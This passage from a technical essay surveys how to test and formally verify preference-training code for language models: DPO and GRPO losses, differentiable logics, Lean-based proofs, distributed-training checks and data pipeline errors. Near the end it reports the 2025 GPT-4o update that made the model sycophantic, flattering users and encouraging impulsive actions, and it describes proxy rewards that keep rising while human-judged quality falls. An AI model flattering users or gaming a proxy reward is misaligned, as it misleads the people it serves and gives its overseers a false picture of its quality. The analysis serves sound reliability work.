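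Substituting these into the two sides gives back $W$ and $V$. In the example pair, their weights are $e^{-12}e^{-14}=e^{-26}$ and $e^{-13}e^{-15}=e^{-28}$. The logarithm of their ratio is 2, the original $\rho$. Richardson and colleagues prove that translating back recovers the original loss for every loss they cover.

The core formula can be read as two statements. If the reference model accepts the chosen response and the policy accepts the rejected one, the policy must also accept the chosen one. If the reference accepts only the chosen response, the policy must not accept the rejected one. Code with a swapped pair would translate into the same statements with the responses exchanged, and a reviewer could spot that error more easily than a misplaced variable in a long subtraction. The researchers themselves find the condition $P_C$ for DPO hard to justify from first principles.

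The same construction explains the figure of 4.3 billion possible losses. With $n$ statements there are $2^n$ combinations of true and false. Each combination can count for the winning side, the losing side, both or neither, which makes $4^{2^n}$ structures. DPO has four statements and 16 combinations, so the number is $4^{16}$, or 4,294,967,296. This is an upper bound, since many of the structures are useless, such as those in which both sides are identical. The swapped loss is also one of the possible structures, and nothing in the logic marks it as malformed.

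Translation also makes some new tests possible. If one structure is logically stronger than another, in a sense the paper defines, its loss is never lower on any data. CPO is stronger than the simple "if $M_r$, then $M_c$" loss. With $p=0.4$ and $q=0.2$, the CPO loss is 0.405 and the simple loss is 0.128. A property-based test could check this inequality on random probabilities.

The analysis can't detect errors in the parts of the loss it sets aside. IPO, a different preference loss, applies a squared function to $\rho$ and has exactly the same preference structure as DPO, so confusing the two wouldn't change the logical formula. A missing minus sign before the logarithm, a negative $\beta$, or averaging log-probabilities instead of summing them wouldn't change it either. The step clause catches the missing minus sign and the negative $\beta$, which both reverse the direction of training,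 so the logical translation would have to supplement the tests rather than replace them. The translation also starts from an equation, and somebody would still have to establish that the equation matches the code.

Richardson and colleagues mainly use the method to search for better losses. In a small trial with a half-billion-parameter model, one new loss won 52% of comparisons against CPO.

### Compiling a constraint into a loss

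*Differentiable logics* translate a logical requirement into a loss. The programmer doesn't write the loss by hand and so can't flip its sign, provided the translation is correct.

*Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) gives the rules for DL2, one of the best-known differentiable logics. A requirement $x\le y$ becomes $\max(x-y,0)$, which is zero when the requirement holds and grows with the size of the violation. "And" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication.

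Suppose a developer wants $\rho$ to be at least zero and the chosen response to stay at least as likely as under the reference model. If training moves the example pair to −14 for the chosen response and −18 for the rejected one, $\rho$ rises from 2 to 3 and the DPO loss falls from 0.598 to 0.554, even though the chosen response has become less likely. DL2 adds 0 for the first requirement and $-13-(-14)=1$ for the second, so the violation shows up in its loss but not in the DPO loss.

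Vehicle, a specification language built on Haskell, applies this idea to neural networks. A developer writes a requirement once, and Vehicle compiles it into a training loss and a query for a separate program, which tries to verify that the trained network meets the requirement. A typical requirement is that small changes to an image's pixels change the network's output only slightly.

The generated loss depends heavily on the choice of logic. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) defines six logics in the Rocq proof assistant (formerly Coq) and proves which desirable properties each one has. The table omits the Yager logic, which has the same pattern as Łukasiewicz.

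| Logic | Sound | Improving one part of an "and" always helps | Repeating a requirement changes nothing | Grouping doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Łukasiewicz | No | No | No | Yes |
| Product | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| DL2 | Yes, without negation | Yes | No | Yes |
| STL | Yes, without negation | Yes | Yes | No |

A logic is *sound* if a formula that scores as completely true really is true. Łukasiewicz logic isn't sound, because it scores "A or B" by adding the scores of A and B and capping the sum at 1. If A is 50% satisfied and B is 60% satisfied, "A or B" counts as fully satisfied, and training would stop although neither holds.

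The second property, shadow-lifting, matters for learning. Gödel logic scores an "and" by its lowest-scoring part. If two requirements score 0.3 and 0.6, improving the second to 0.9 leaves the total at 0.3, so training doesn't reward the improvement. Product logic multiplies the scores, so the same improvement raises the total from 0.18 to 0.27. But it also gives a requirement extra weight if somebody writes it twice. Earlier researchers proved that no logic can have all three of the properties in the last three columns, so a tool such as Vehicle may have to offer several logics.

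These proofs cover the translation from logic to loss, not the compiler's code, and they don't show that a trained network will meet the requirement. A more basic limit for preference training is that developers can't write down what makes an answer good, which is why they collect comparisons from people. They could add a few side conditions in DL2, such as the one about the chosen response, but would still need the preference data for everything else.

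### When the specification is wrong too

Dwarakanath and colleagues object to formal specifications because nobody can check whether the specification itself is correct. The history of differentiable logics supports their objection. In *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023) gave several of these logics a common language, with proofs on paper. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), some of whom had co-written that work, report in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* that formalizing it in Rocq exposed errors. One error was in the scaling of comparisons, which were supposed to score between 0 and 1. The scaling had seemed so obviously right that nobody had written a proof, and the error came to light when Rocq required one. A published argument that STL has the shadow-lifting property was also missing cases.

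Rocq could find those errors because it could check the definitions against a separate requirement that scores stay within a certain range. Without such a requirement, Rocq would have accepted the definitions.

The appendix of the DPO paper prints the loss formula in one place with the two responses swapped. If a programmer copied that version into the code and a tester copied it into the reference implementation, the two would agree on every input. The code would also pass an exchange clause derived from the same formula, because the clause would have the wrong sign too. It would fail the step clause, which a tester can write without the formula, knowing only that training on a pair should favour the chosen response.

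A team can easily test whether a specification has this kind of independence by inserting bugs on purpose, such as swapping the responses, deleting a minus sign or removing the reference model, and checking whether any clause fails. If none does, the specification is too weak or has the same mistake as the code.

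## Can training code be proved correct?

Property-based tests can miss bugs that a proof would rule out. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) used proofs to build a small training system called Certigrad. They wrote it in the proof assistant Lean and stated a theorem that defined what correct code would do. Then they tried to prove the theorem and fixed the code wherever the proof failed.

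### How a stuck proof exposes a bug

They illustrate the method with the softplus function, $\log(1+e^x)$. (The DPO loss is the softplus of $-z$.) Suppose a programmer believes that its derivative is $1/(1+e^x)$ and asks Lean to confirm this for every $x$. Lean applies the known rules for logarithms and exponentials, which leaves one equation to prove:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^x} = \frac{e^x}{1+e^x}$$

This equation is true only at $x=0$, so nobody can finish the proof. Its right-hand side is what the program should have returned. Once the programmer corrects the code, the same proof succeeds. The faulty version would have passed a test at $x=0$, which is the margin at which a DPO run normally starts.

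A sign error in a KL penalty would block a proof in the same way. Selsam and colleagues imagine a programmer who works out part of the KL divergence between two normal distributions by hand and gets the sign of the squared mean wrong. For a distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the divergence from a standard normal is 2. With the wrong sign, it comes out as −2, so the penalty would reward the model for moving away from the standard normal. Certigrad includes a calculation of this kind and a proof that it is correct.

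### What Certigrad proved and assumed

Certigrad trains stochastic computation graphs, the representation that Schulman and colleagues proposed for programs that sample. Its main theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{bprop}(g,\theta,X)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cost}(g,X)\big]$$

where $g$ is the graph, $X$ holds the values at its nodes in one run, bprop is the gradient that the code returns, and cost is the number to lower. The right-hand side differentiates the average itself, including the effect of the weights on what the program samples. Code that differentiated $k_3$ with the samples held fixed would fail this theorem.

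The researchers started with a function that always returned zero and used the unfinished proof to work out what it should return instead. After proving a simple version correct, they wrote a faster one that stored intermediate results and tried to prove that the two were equivalent. The new code was short but contained two errors, one conceptual and one syntactic, which they found while attempting the proof.

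It also exposed errors in the theorem. Its first version lacked some necessary conditions, such as that no two nodes share an identifier. The researchers later found that they also had to require certain integrals to exist, but adding those requirements didn't change the code.

As a trial, they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, on images of handwritten digits. On two processor cores, the loss fell as fast as it did with the TensorFlow library, and each pass through the data took 7% longer. The proofs don't slow training, because Lean checks them once during development. Writing the proofs added substantially to the work, but the researchers found that they no longer had to keep in mind how all the parts fitted together.

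Certigrad's speed depended on leaving some code unproved. Its proofs use exact real numbers, but the running program uses rounded ones and uses Eigen, an ordinary C++ library, for matrix arithmetic. If Eigen multiplied matrices incorrectly, the gradients would be wrong even though the theorem was true.

Selsam and colleagues also assumed standard facts of mathematics instead of proving them, which is risky because one false assumption can make anything provable. For example, assuming $x/x=1$ without the condition $x\neq0$ leads to a proof that $0=1$. They deliberately left such conditions out of their first draft to save time, then restored them after finishing the main proof.

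### Random programs as ordinary functions

Random programs are awkward to reason about in Lean because they usually have to be represented as nested integrals, which Lean can't simplify automatically. Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization*, avoided most of this difficulty by drawing the random numbers in advance. For example, the two-response policy from the discussion of gradients would become a function that takes a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and returns A if $u<0.8$ and B otherwise. Lean can evaluate this function like any other, and a claim about probabilities becomes a claim about which values of $u$ give which result.

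They applied this to a statistical model used to check selection procedures for discrimination. The model is supposed to satisfy the "four-fifths rule", which requires a minority's selection rate to be at least 80% of the majority's. If the majority's rate is 0.5, the minimum is 0.4, and the model might draw a minority rate of 0.45. Every $u$ below 0.4 is also below 0.45, so anyone selected at the minimum rate is also selected at the actual rate. The general proof makes the same comparison between the two sets of $u$.

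In a second case, they proved that a classifier with a single threshold becomes accurate with enough examples. Writing this textbook argument in Lean revealed errors and missing steps in several published versions.

Both programs are tiny. Translating a large program with complicated loops might make it harder to understand. Text generation is such a loop, since the model keeps sampling until it ends its response. For training, the researchers suggest treating each gradient calculation as an ordinary function and confining the randomness to the loop around it.

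Also in 2020, Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues used Coq in *CertRL* to prove that two classic reinforcement learning methods, value iteration and policy iteration, converge. Value iteration repeatedly updates an estimate of the future reward from each state. If a reward one step later counts for 90% as much, two estimates that differ by at most 10 will differ by at most 9 after one update, so repeated updates bring all starting estimates toward the same answer. These methods work on problems with a manageable number of states, but there are too many possible texts to treat each one as a state.

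### One graph for running and proving

TorchLean, a framework by George and colleagues, is a much broader attempt to connect machine-learning code with proofs. People who verify neural networks usually export a trained model to another format and analyse the copy. If the conversion changes a mask or a padding rule, the proof is about a different function. TorchLean uses the same computation graph to run a model, differentiate it and prove facts about it.

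Each node in the graph records an operation, its inputs and the shape of its output. TorchLean defines a tensor as a function from positions to values. For example, a table of 2 responses by 8 tokens is a function that takes a response number below 2 and returns another function, which takes a token number below 8 and returns the value at that position. Asking for a ninth token is a type error. Broadcasting is an explicit operation with its own type, so it can't happen by accident.

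The researchers proved that translating a program into this graph preserves its result, but only for a restricted set of programs. Their central theorem covers reverse-mode differentiation, the method that PyTorch uses:

$$\mathrm{backprop}(G,x,\bar y) = \big(D[\![G]\!](x)\big)^{\top}\bar y$$

Here $[\![G]\!]$ is the function that graph $G$ computes, $D$ is its derivative, and $\bar y$ specifies the combination of outputs to differentiate. When $G$ computes a loss, the output is a single number, $\bar y$ is 1, and the result is the gradient.

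The DPO pair used throughout shows how this works. The program computes the values from top to bottom, then the gradients from bottom to top:

| Node | Value | Gradient of the loss with respect to it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's log-probability, chosen | −12 | −0.045 |
| Policy's log-probability, rejected | −15 | 0.045 |
| Chosen minus rejected | 3 | −0.045 |
| Subtract the reference model's difference, 1 | 2 | −0.045 |
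| Multiply by $\beta=0.1$ | 0.2 | −0.450 |
| Softplus of the negated margin (the loss) | 0.598 | 1 |

Each backward step uses a rule for one operation, such as "multiplying by 0.1 multiplies the gradient by 0.1". George and colleagues proved these rules one operation at a time. They then proved that adding a node with a correct rule to a correct graph gives another correct graph, which extends the result to graphs of any size.

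Subtraction, multiplication and softplus all have proved rules, so the theorem would cover this calculation. It doesn't yet cover the language model that supplies the log-probabilities. The listed gaps include full GPT-style models, masked decoder blocks (which stop a model from reading ahead), random sampling and `detach`.

TorchLean's theorem, unlike Certigrad's, is about the derivative of a fixed graph. If a programmer samples a response and puts $k_3$ in the graph, the theorem guarantees the exact derivative of $k_3$, which is the wrong gradient for the intended KL penalty.

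Some of TorchLean's smaller proofs are closer to the bugs described earlier. One shows that a masked sum over two joined lists of positions equals the sum over the first list plus the sum over the second. This justifies adding up token losses across micro-batches. An attempt to prove the same for averages would fail, because the example with 2 tokens and 8 tokens would require 0.60 to equal 0.75. Another proof shows that changing the targets at unselected positions can't change a masked loss.

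### Rounding

A proof about real numbers can approve code that fails on a computer. Suppose a model gives two possible tokens scores of 100 and 99. The log-probability of the first is

$$100-\log(e^{100}+e^{99}) \approx -0.313$$

But $e^{100}$ is about $2.7\times10^{43}$, and the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about $3.4\times10^{38}$, so the computer replaces the exponentials with infinity and returns minus infinity. Subtracting 100 from both scores first avoids the problem. The two methods are equal over the real numbers, so a proof that ignores rounding applies equally to both.

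Lean's proof checker can't examine operations on Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, because Lean runs those operations as outside code. George and colleagues therefore wrote a bit-level model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic in Lean itself, including infinities and "not a number" values. They proved that its core operations give the exact result, correctly rounded, as long as nothing overflows.

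Unstable log-softmax code like this is one of three bugs the TorchLean paper uses as demonstrations. In another, the code adds a list of biases along the wrong axis of a table, which the types can reject. In the third, a faulty mask lets a model read later tokens. This would be serious for a preference loss, because the model could see the token whose probability it was supposed to predict. The property to prove is that changing later tokens leaves earlier outputs unchanged, which has the same form as the rule that a hidden chain of thought must not change the reward. All three examples are small by design, so they don't show how many bugs TorchLean would catch in a real project.

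The bit-level model is extremely slow to run. In one experiment, a stage of training a neural controller (a network that steers a physical system) took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with the bit-level arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long. At that rate, a training run that takes a day in Python would take more than 200 years. Certigrad was fast because it left the arithmetic to Eigen. TorchLean can also use ordinary floating-point numbers or graphics processors (GPUs), but then the proofs no longer cover the arithmetic.

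### Reinforcement learning in TorchLean

TorchLean's *Reinforcement Learning Stack* guide centres on PPO, the method that GRPO adapts. TorchLean defines PPO's returns and advantages in Lean and passes the same definitions to the training code, which makes it easier to tell later which formula a run used. It has trained agents with PPO on a small grid world, pole balancing and the Atari game Pong.

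The theorems cover less than the examples. Among them are proofs that value estimates converge in finite problems and that a full storage buffer drops its oldest entry. Another proof links a successful run of the bit-level model to correctly rounded arithmetic for selected formulas, including the clipped PPO ratio. According to the guide, none of this proves that PPO converges.

The guide doesn't include DPO, GRPO or any other loss on preference pairs, but a reward-model loss would need only a small addition. TorchLean already has binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. When the correct answer is "yes", it equals $-\log\sigma(z)$, which is the reward-model loss if $z$ is the chosen score minus the rejected score.

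### What people still have to trust

Lean's proof checker is small, and many people have examined it. Most of the risk is elsewhere.

GPU code is the largest unproved part. TorchLean specifies what each GPU routine should compute and tests the routines against that specification, but does not prove them correct. Even a correct routine may give slightly different results from run to run, because the order of additions can change and affects rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ is 0, while $(10^8-10^8)+1$ is 1.

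Tests can make the assumption about GPU code more credible, but only for the settings tested. Wen and colleagues ran one training step on a few real layers of a model and compared the gradients with those from a separate implementation on a CPU. To avoid mistaking rounding for a bug, they reported a fault only if the difference exceeded four times the larger of two measured noise levels.

Any proof also relies on assumptions about data from outside Lean. When a Python program supplies the environment, TorchLean checks each observation's shape, each action's range and whether the numbers are finite. A similar check on preference data could reject a missing score but not a pair whose preferred and rejected responses were swapped, because both responses are valid text.

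People also have to read the theorem itself, not just its name. TorchLean includes a theorem stating that FlashAttention, a fast way to compute part of a language model, equals the ordinary method. In the paper's simplified listing, the fast version is defined as the ordinary one, so the proof is a single step. George and colleagues say explicitly that the theorem doesn't cover any GPU program, but someone who saw only its name could easily think it was a proof about the widely used GPU code.

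A proof about a program doesn't show that a company used that program to train a particular model. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, address this by taking quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour during training and occasionally demanding a replay of part of the run. Their method, which they tested on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, can also establish whether particular data was included. It would also certify a faithful run of faulty code, so it complements a correctness proof but doesn't replace one.

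### Splitting a run across processors

The most successful proofs at the scale of current language models show only that a run on many processors computes the same thing as the original single-device program.

Suppose a program needs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3+w_4x_4$. One processor computes and adds the first two products, another does the same for the last two, and a further step should add the partial sums. If that step is missing, the first processor continues with only $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. A numerical test can compare the result with a single-device run, but rounding can also make the two differ, and the largest models don't fit on one device. A symbolic check compares the expressions themselves, so it finds the missing terms without running the model.

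*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) scaled this idea up to the training plans for Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). It divided each plan into stages that a computer could check in parallel, and replaced huge arrays with smaller ones without invalidating the result.

*TrainVerify* guarantees correctness only relative to the single-device program, so if that program swaps the chosen and rejected responses, a correct distributed version must swap them too. The approach is better suited to catching errors that splitting the computation introduces. In principle, it could catch the gradient-accumulation bug, since the average of two micro-batch averages is a different expression from the average over all tokens.

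Other systems, including Aerify, Entangle and Scalify, compare programs by rewriting them. They start with rules such as $a+b=b+a$, collect all the equivalent forms of an expression, and check whether the two programs end up in the same collection. A missing rule can make equivalent programs look different. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) presents a system that finds new rules during the check and applies it to versions of a model written for different frameworks. Such a tool might one day compare the preference losses in two training libraries, though it would not detect a mistake copied into both.

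### What a proof of a DPO or GRPO trainer would state

For DPO with the simplest optimizer, the main theorem would be that one training step on any batch of $N$ preference pairs changes the weights to

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\text{DPO}}\big(\theta;\,x_i,\,y_{c,i},\,y_{r,i}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Proving it for real training code would take several smaller results, and the systems described here supply some of them.

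| What someone must prove | What these systems provide |
|---|---|
| The code's loss equals the DPO formula for every batch | The necessary operations, but no DPO loss |
| The log-probabilities cover exactly the response tokens, and the model can't read ahead | Proofs about masked sums and a definition of masked attention |
| Differentiation returns the gradient of that loss | A general theorem in TorchLean, without full language models |
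| The optimizer applies its update rule to the right weights | Working optimizers, with types that match each gradient's shape to its weights |
| Splitting the work across processors doesn't change the update | Checks of very large training plans in *TrainVerify* |
| Rounding errors stay small | A model of 32-bit arithmetic, without a proved link to GPUs |

These results can't yet be combined. TorchLean and *TrainVerify* represent programs differently, so combining them would also require a proof that both give each operation the same meaning.

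A proof about the loss function alone is much more feasible. A short Lean proof could replace the random test of the exchange clause, $L(z)-L(-z)=-z$, at least for exact arithmetic. The proof would rule out a swap inside the loss function, but not one in the code that calls it.

Stating a theorem about GRPO requires more decisions. Hugging Face documents that by default TRL does not divide by each response's length or apply a KL penalty, so TRL's default code would not satisfy a theorem based on the original formula. The formula is also undefined when every response in a group earns the same reward, because the standard deviation is then zero. Lean's mathematical library defines division by zero as zero, which would give every response an advantage of zero. Floating-point code would instead compute zero divided by zero as "not a number". The theorem would have to exclude this case or specify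 what the code should do.

The clipping step causes a subtler difficulty because GRPO takes the smaller of two terms, and TorchLean's proved rule for a minimum doesn't cover ties. At the first update on a fresh batch, every ratio is 1, so the two terms are equal for every token. The gradient still exists, because clipping doesn't change ratios near 1 and so both terms are the same function there, but this would need its own proof.

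The most important decision is which objective the theorem refers to. Code that differentiates $k_3$ could satisfy a theorem about GRPO's own formula. It would not satisfy a theorem about the expected reward minus the intended KL penalty, but neither would GRPO's deliberate clipping. To catch the $k_3$ error and still allow clipping, the theorem would have to require the exact gradient of the KL penalty and the clipped formula for the reward.

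## Which errors lie outside the code these tools read?

Even a training program proven fully correct would depend on its inputs. Other programs turn conversations into tokens, mark responses as chosen or rejected, and record how likely the policy was to write each token. A mistake in any of these steps changes what the model learns, even if the loss code is correct. People also choose the objective, and they may choose a bad one.

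### End tokens and chat templates

A chat template joins the messages of a conversation into one text, with markers that show who is speaking. A tokenizer then converts the text into tokens. Each response should end with an end-of-sequence token, which makes the software stop generating. Both the template and the tokenizer can add this token, so a response may end with two, or with none if a programmer has turned this off in both.

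If responses lack end tokens, DPO doesn't directly train the model to stop. Suppose the chosen response is "Paris." and the rejected one is "Paris. It has 40 million residents." The shared tokens cancel in the margin, so training only makes that false sentence less likely, and the model may add a different one instead. With end tokens, the loss also rewards the model for stopping after "Paris."

A doubled end token does less harm in DPO, because both responses have it. It could matter more for a reward model, which usually outputs its score at the last token. If the training responses ended with two end tokens and the policy's responses end with one, the score comes from a position never used in training.

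With a mismatched chat template, the model learns preferences in one format while users talk to it in another. Models can be very sensitive to format. Masters and colleagues report that changing only the prompt template shifted the scores of Mistral and Mixtral models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by up to 24.6 percentage points.

Type checkers can't detect these faults, because an array with the wrong markers still has the right type and shape. Wen and colleagues looked for them by running every row of their test data through each framework's data pipeline and comparing the tokens and labels with a reference built from the model's official template and tokenizer. This comparison needs no graphics processor, and it found most of their 12 token and mask problems before any training run. They also cite a concurrent study in which Tran and Dang compared two independent sets of training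 software and found that the fault with the largest effect on the trained model was in the formatting of the data.

In reinforcement learning, errors can also arise when the generating program passes text to the trainer. A policy might write "unable" as two tokens, "un" and "able", although the tokenizer would encode the word as one. If the trainer receives plain text, it encodes the word again and computes the probability of a token that the policy never chose. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) recommends passing the original token IDs instead, which removes the problem.

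### Swapped columns in a dataset

Type checking can't detect that a data file lists the rejected responses under "chosen", but people can find this error by reading the data. If a careful reader agrees with correct labels 70% of the time, the chance that they agree with half or fewer of the labels on 50 random, correctly labeled pairs is about 0.2%, so a fully swapped file is easy to spot.

A partial swap is harder to find. Developers often merge several datasets, and one of them may use the opposite column order. If that dataset supplies a tenth of the pairs, the reader's expected agreement falls only from 70% to 66%, a drop too small to detect reliably with 50 pairs. Reading 50 pairs from each dataset would reveal the swap.

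### Two programs, two probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a fast program such as vLLM usually writes the responses, and a separate trainer computes the gradients. Even with identical weights, the two can give the same token different probabilities, because they round numbers differently and add them in a different order. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny rounding difference can send the token to a different one.

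The GRPO formula assumes that the older policy gave each token a single probability. With two programs there are two, and their ratio is

$$m_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{trainer}}(y_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{generator}}(y_{i,t})}$$

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show where this ratio enters the objective. It multiplies each token's clipped term in the GRPO formula:

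$$m_{i,t}\,\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)$$

Here $w_{i,t}$ uses the trainer's probabilities for both the current and the older policy. If the generator gives a token a probability of 0.25 and the trainer gives it 0.20, the token appears too often in the training data, and its weight of 0.8 corrects for this.

The size of the correction depends on how confident the model is. If $p$ is the trainer's probability for the token and $d$ is the gap between the two programs in log-odds, then

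$$m = p + (1-p)\,e^{d}$$

For $d=1$, the ratio is 1.02 when $p=0.99$ but 2.55 when $p=0.1$.

Applying the exact ratio removes the bias for each token, given the text before it, but can make training unstable. In one trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues measured an average of about 7 for $e^{d}$ and about 9.2 million for its square. A few tokens to which the programs assign very different probabilities can therefore dominate an update.

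Most fixes accept some bias to avoid this. According to Li and colleagues, Yao and others reported in 2025 that vLLM and a common PyTorch training system gave different probabilities at identical weights, and proposed capping the ratio between them. Another method drops tokens whose ratio is outside a fixed range. Yu and colleagues tighten the cap as the model's confidence rises, and their method had the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tested. Other fixes from 2025 reduce the disagreement itself by training in a more precise number format, keeping the order of additions constant, or making both programs select the same sub-networks.

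*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the harm from mismatched probabilities by using a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with a simple reinforcement-learning method. The training reward reached 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with vLLM as the generator, but rose to 0.753 with the matched generator.

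They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. In GRPO, programmers can take the older policy's probabilities from either the generator or the trainer. With the matched generator, the reward stayed around 0.93. When vLLM generated the samples and the trainer supplied the probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps and later to almost zero. The usual KL estimates in that run looked normal while the reward was already falling. When vLLM also supplied the probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4.

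Another test checked whether each token's probability moved in the direction indicated by its advantage. During the first ten training steps with vLLM, 17.3% of token probabilities moved the wrong way, compared with none for the matched generator. The test did not measure the size of these changes, so many may have been tiny.

Besides rounding differently, the generator may have out-of-date weights, which add to the mismatch. Li and colleagues tested the two causes separately in short runs that trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle. One generator used low-precision numbers, while another kept its original weights for all 40 steps. The model solved 8.2% of test problems before training and 46.5% after training with an up-to-date, ordinary-precision generator.

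| Correction | Accuracy with low precision | Accuracy with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped ratio | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centring subtracts the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the generator's probabilities, an average that would be zero if the two programs agreed. It fully repaired the low-precision run but did little for the run with old weights. The researchers explain that rounding causes a roughly constant error, while the error from old weights grows with every update. Their method therefore also copies fresh weights to the generator when the ratios become too uneven.

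These corrections may not be enough for longer runs. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that they sometimes only delayed a collapse. It proposes adjusting the learning rate during training instead.

Nominal types could prevent code from using the generator's log-probabilities in place of the trainer's, but using either set failed in the GRPO experiment. A proof that ignores rounding wouldn't reveal the problem either.

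### Learning rules from healthy runs

Some tools look for errors during training. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, which learns rules from runs that work and checks whether new runs follow them. Almost a third of the 88 silent errors in the paper's study came from below the training code that a type checker reads (12% from hardware, 12% from mathematical routines and 8% from compilers), which suggests why checking during training is useful.

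Their main example is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model trained in 2022 on 384 graphics processors. The run divided most layers among processors but gave each processor a full copy of certain small layers, and these copies should have stayed identical. Because of a bug in the DeepSpeed library, only the first processor limited the size of its gradients for those layers, so the copies drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers didn't notice the problem for ten days.

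TrainCheck first records function calls and changes to the model during a healthy run. It then generates candidate rules from a few templates, such as "these two values stay equal" or "this function call always includes that one", and searches for conditions that distinguish cases where a rule holds from cases where it fails.

In a small two-processor run, only about one in 39 pairs of weights matched. The matching pairs were copies of undivided layers on different processors. TrainCheck made those two features the condition for the rule. It left out the fact that the weights were on graphics processors, because that was also true of pairs that differed. When the researchers reproduced the BLOOM bug, the rule detected it in the third training step, one step after the faulty code first ran.

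Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step. Monitors that tracked loss, accuracy and gradient size together found two, and tools that check array shapes found one. TrainCheck also helped find six new bugs. When it learned from five or six example programs, fewer than 2% of its rules raised false alarms on healthy programs. Checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2%, although very small programs ran up to 1.6 times slower.

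None of the 20 errors was in a preference loss, and TrainCheck would probably miss many errors in one. To save time, it records a short fingerprint of each array instead of its values. This lets it detect when two copies that should match differ, but not when a reward has the wrong sign. A run with the preferred and rejected responses swapped still calls the right functions in the right order and updates the weights at every step. If the example runs contain the same bug, TrainCheck may infer the faulty behaviour as a rule.

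To catch some of these errors, developers could keep a few dozen response pairs with an obvious winner, label them separately from the training data, and check during training that the policy increasingly favours the better responses. This would reveal a reversed objective whether the mistake was in the loss, the data loader or the dataset.

### A reward that worked as written

None of these checks helps if the developers reward the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later.

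The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Invented numbers show how this can happen without a coding error:

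| Response | Main reward | User rating | Main reward only | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

Adding the user rating makes the flattering response score higher. Both signals are rewards that training should raise, so the types are correct, and a proof could confirm that the code computes the equal mix. OpenAI didn't publish its formula or code, so outsiders can't rule out a bug, but its explanation doesn't require one.

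A property-based test might have given a warning by keeping the question and correct answer the same, changing only the user's stated opinion, and checking that the reward stayed the same. A reward based on user ratings would probably fail this test, since OpenAI acknowledges that such ratings can favour agreeable responses. But someone would have had to think of the test, and OpenAI's launch process included no evaluation for sycophancy even though its published guidelines already discouraged it.

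OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

### Noisy labels and proxies

Preference labels contain mistakes, and the type of mistake matters more than the number. Suppose 90% of judges would prefer response A to response B, but a fifth of all labels are flipped at random. A then wins 74% of the time in the data, because $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$. A reward model that fits these data perfectly still scores A higher, but by 1.05 points instead of 2.20.

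Systematic mistakes are more harmful. If judges tend to choose the longer answer even when it is worse, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and more data from the same judges reinforces this. The Bradley–Terry loss works correctly in both cases, because its purpose is to train the model to predict the labels.

Even with good labels, a reward model is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Suppose its score is the true quality of a response plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves centered on zero with the same spread. A response that scores 4 then has an expected quality of only 2, because selecting for high scores also selects for large errors. If the reward model scores a few unusual responses far too high, poor answers can get the highest scores.

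In experiments that Bajaj cites, once the policy had moved far enough from its reference model, the proxy reward kept rising while human preference for its answers fell. Neither the reward curve nor the KL curve showed the decline. Detecting it requires a separate measure of quality, such as new human judgements.

### How much do implementation bugs matter for alignment?

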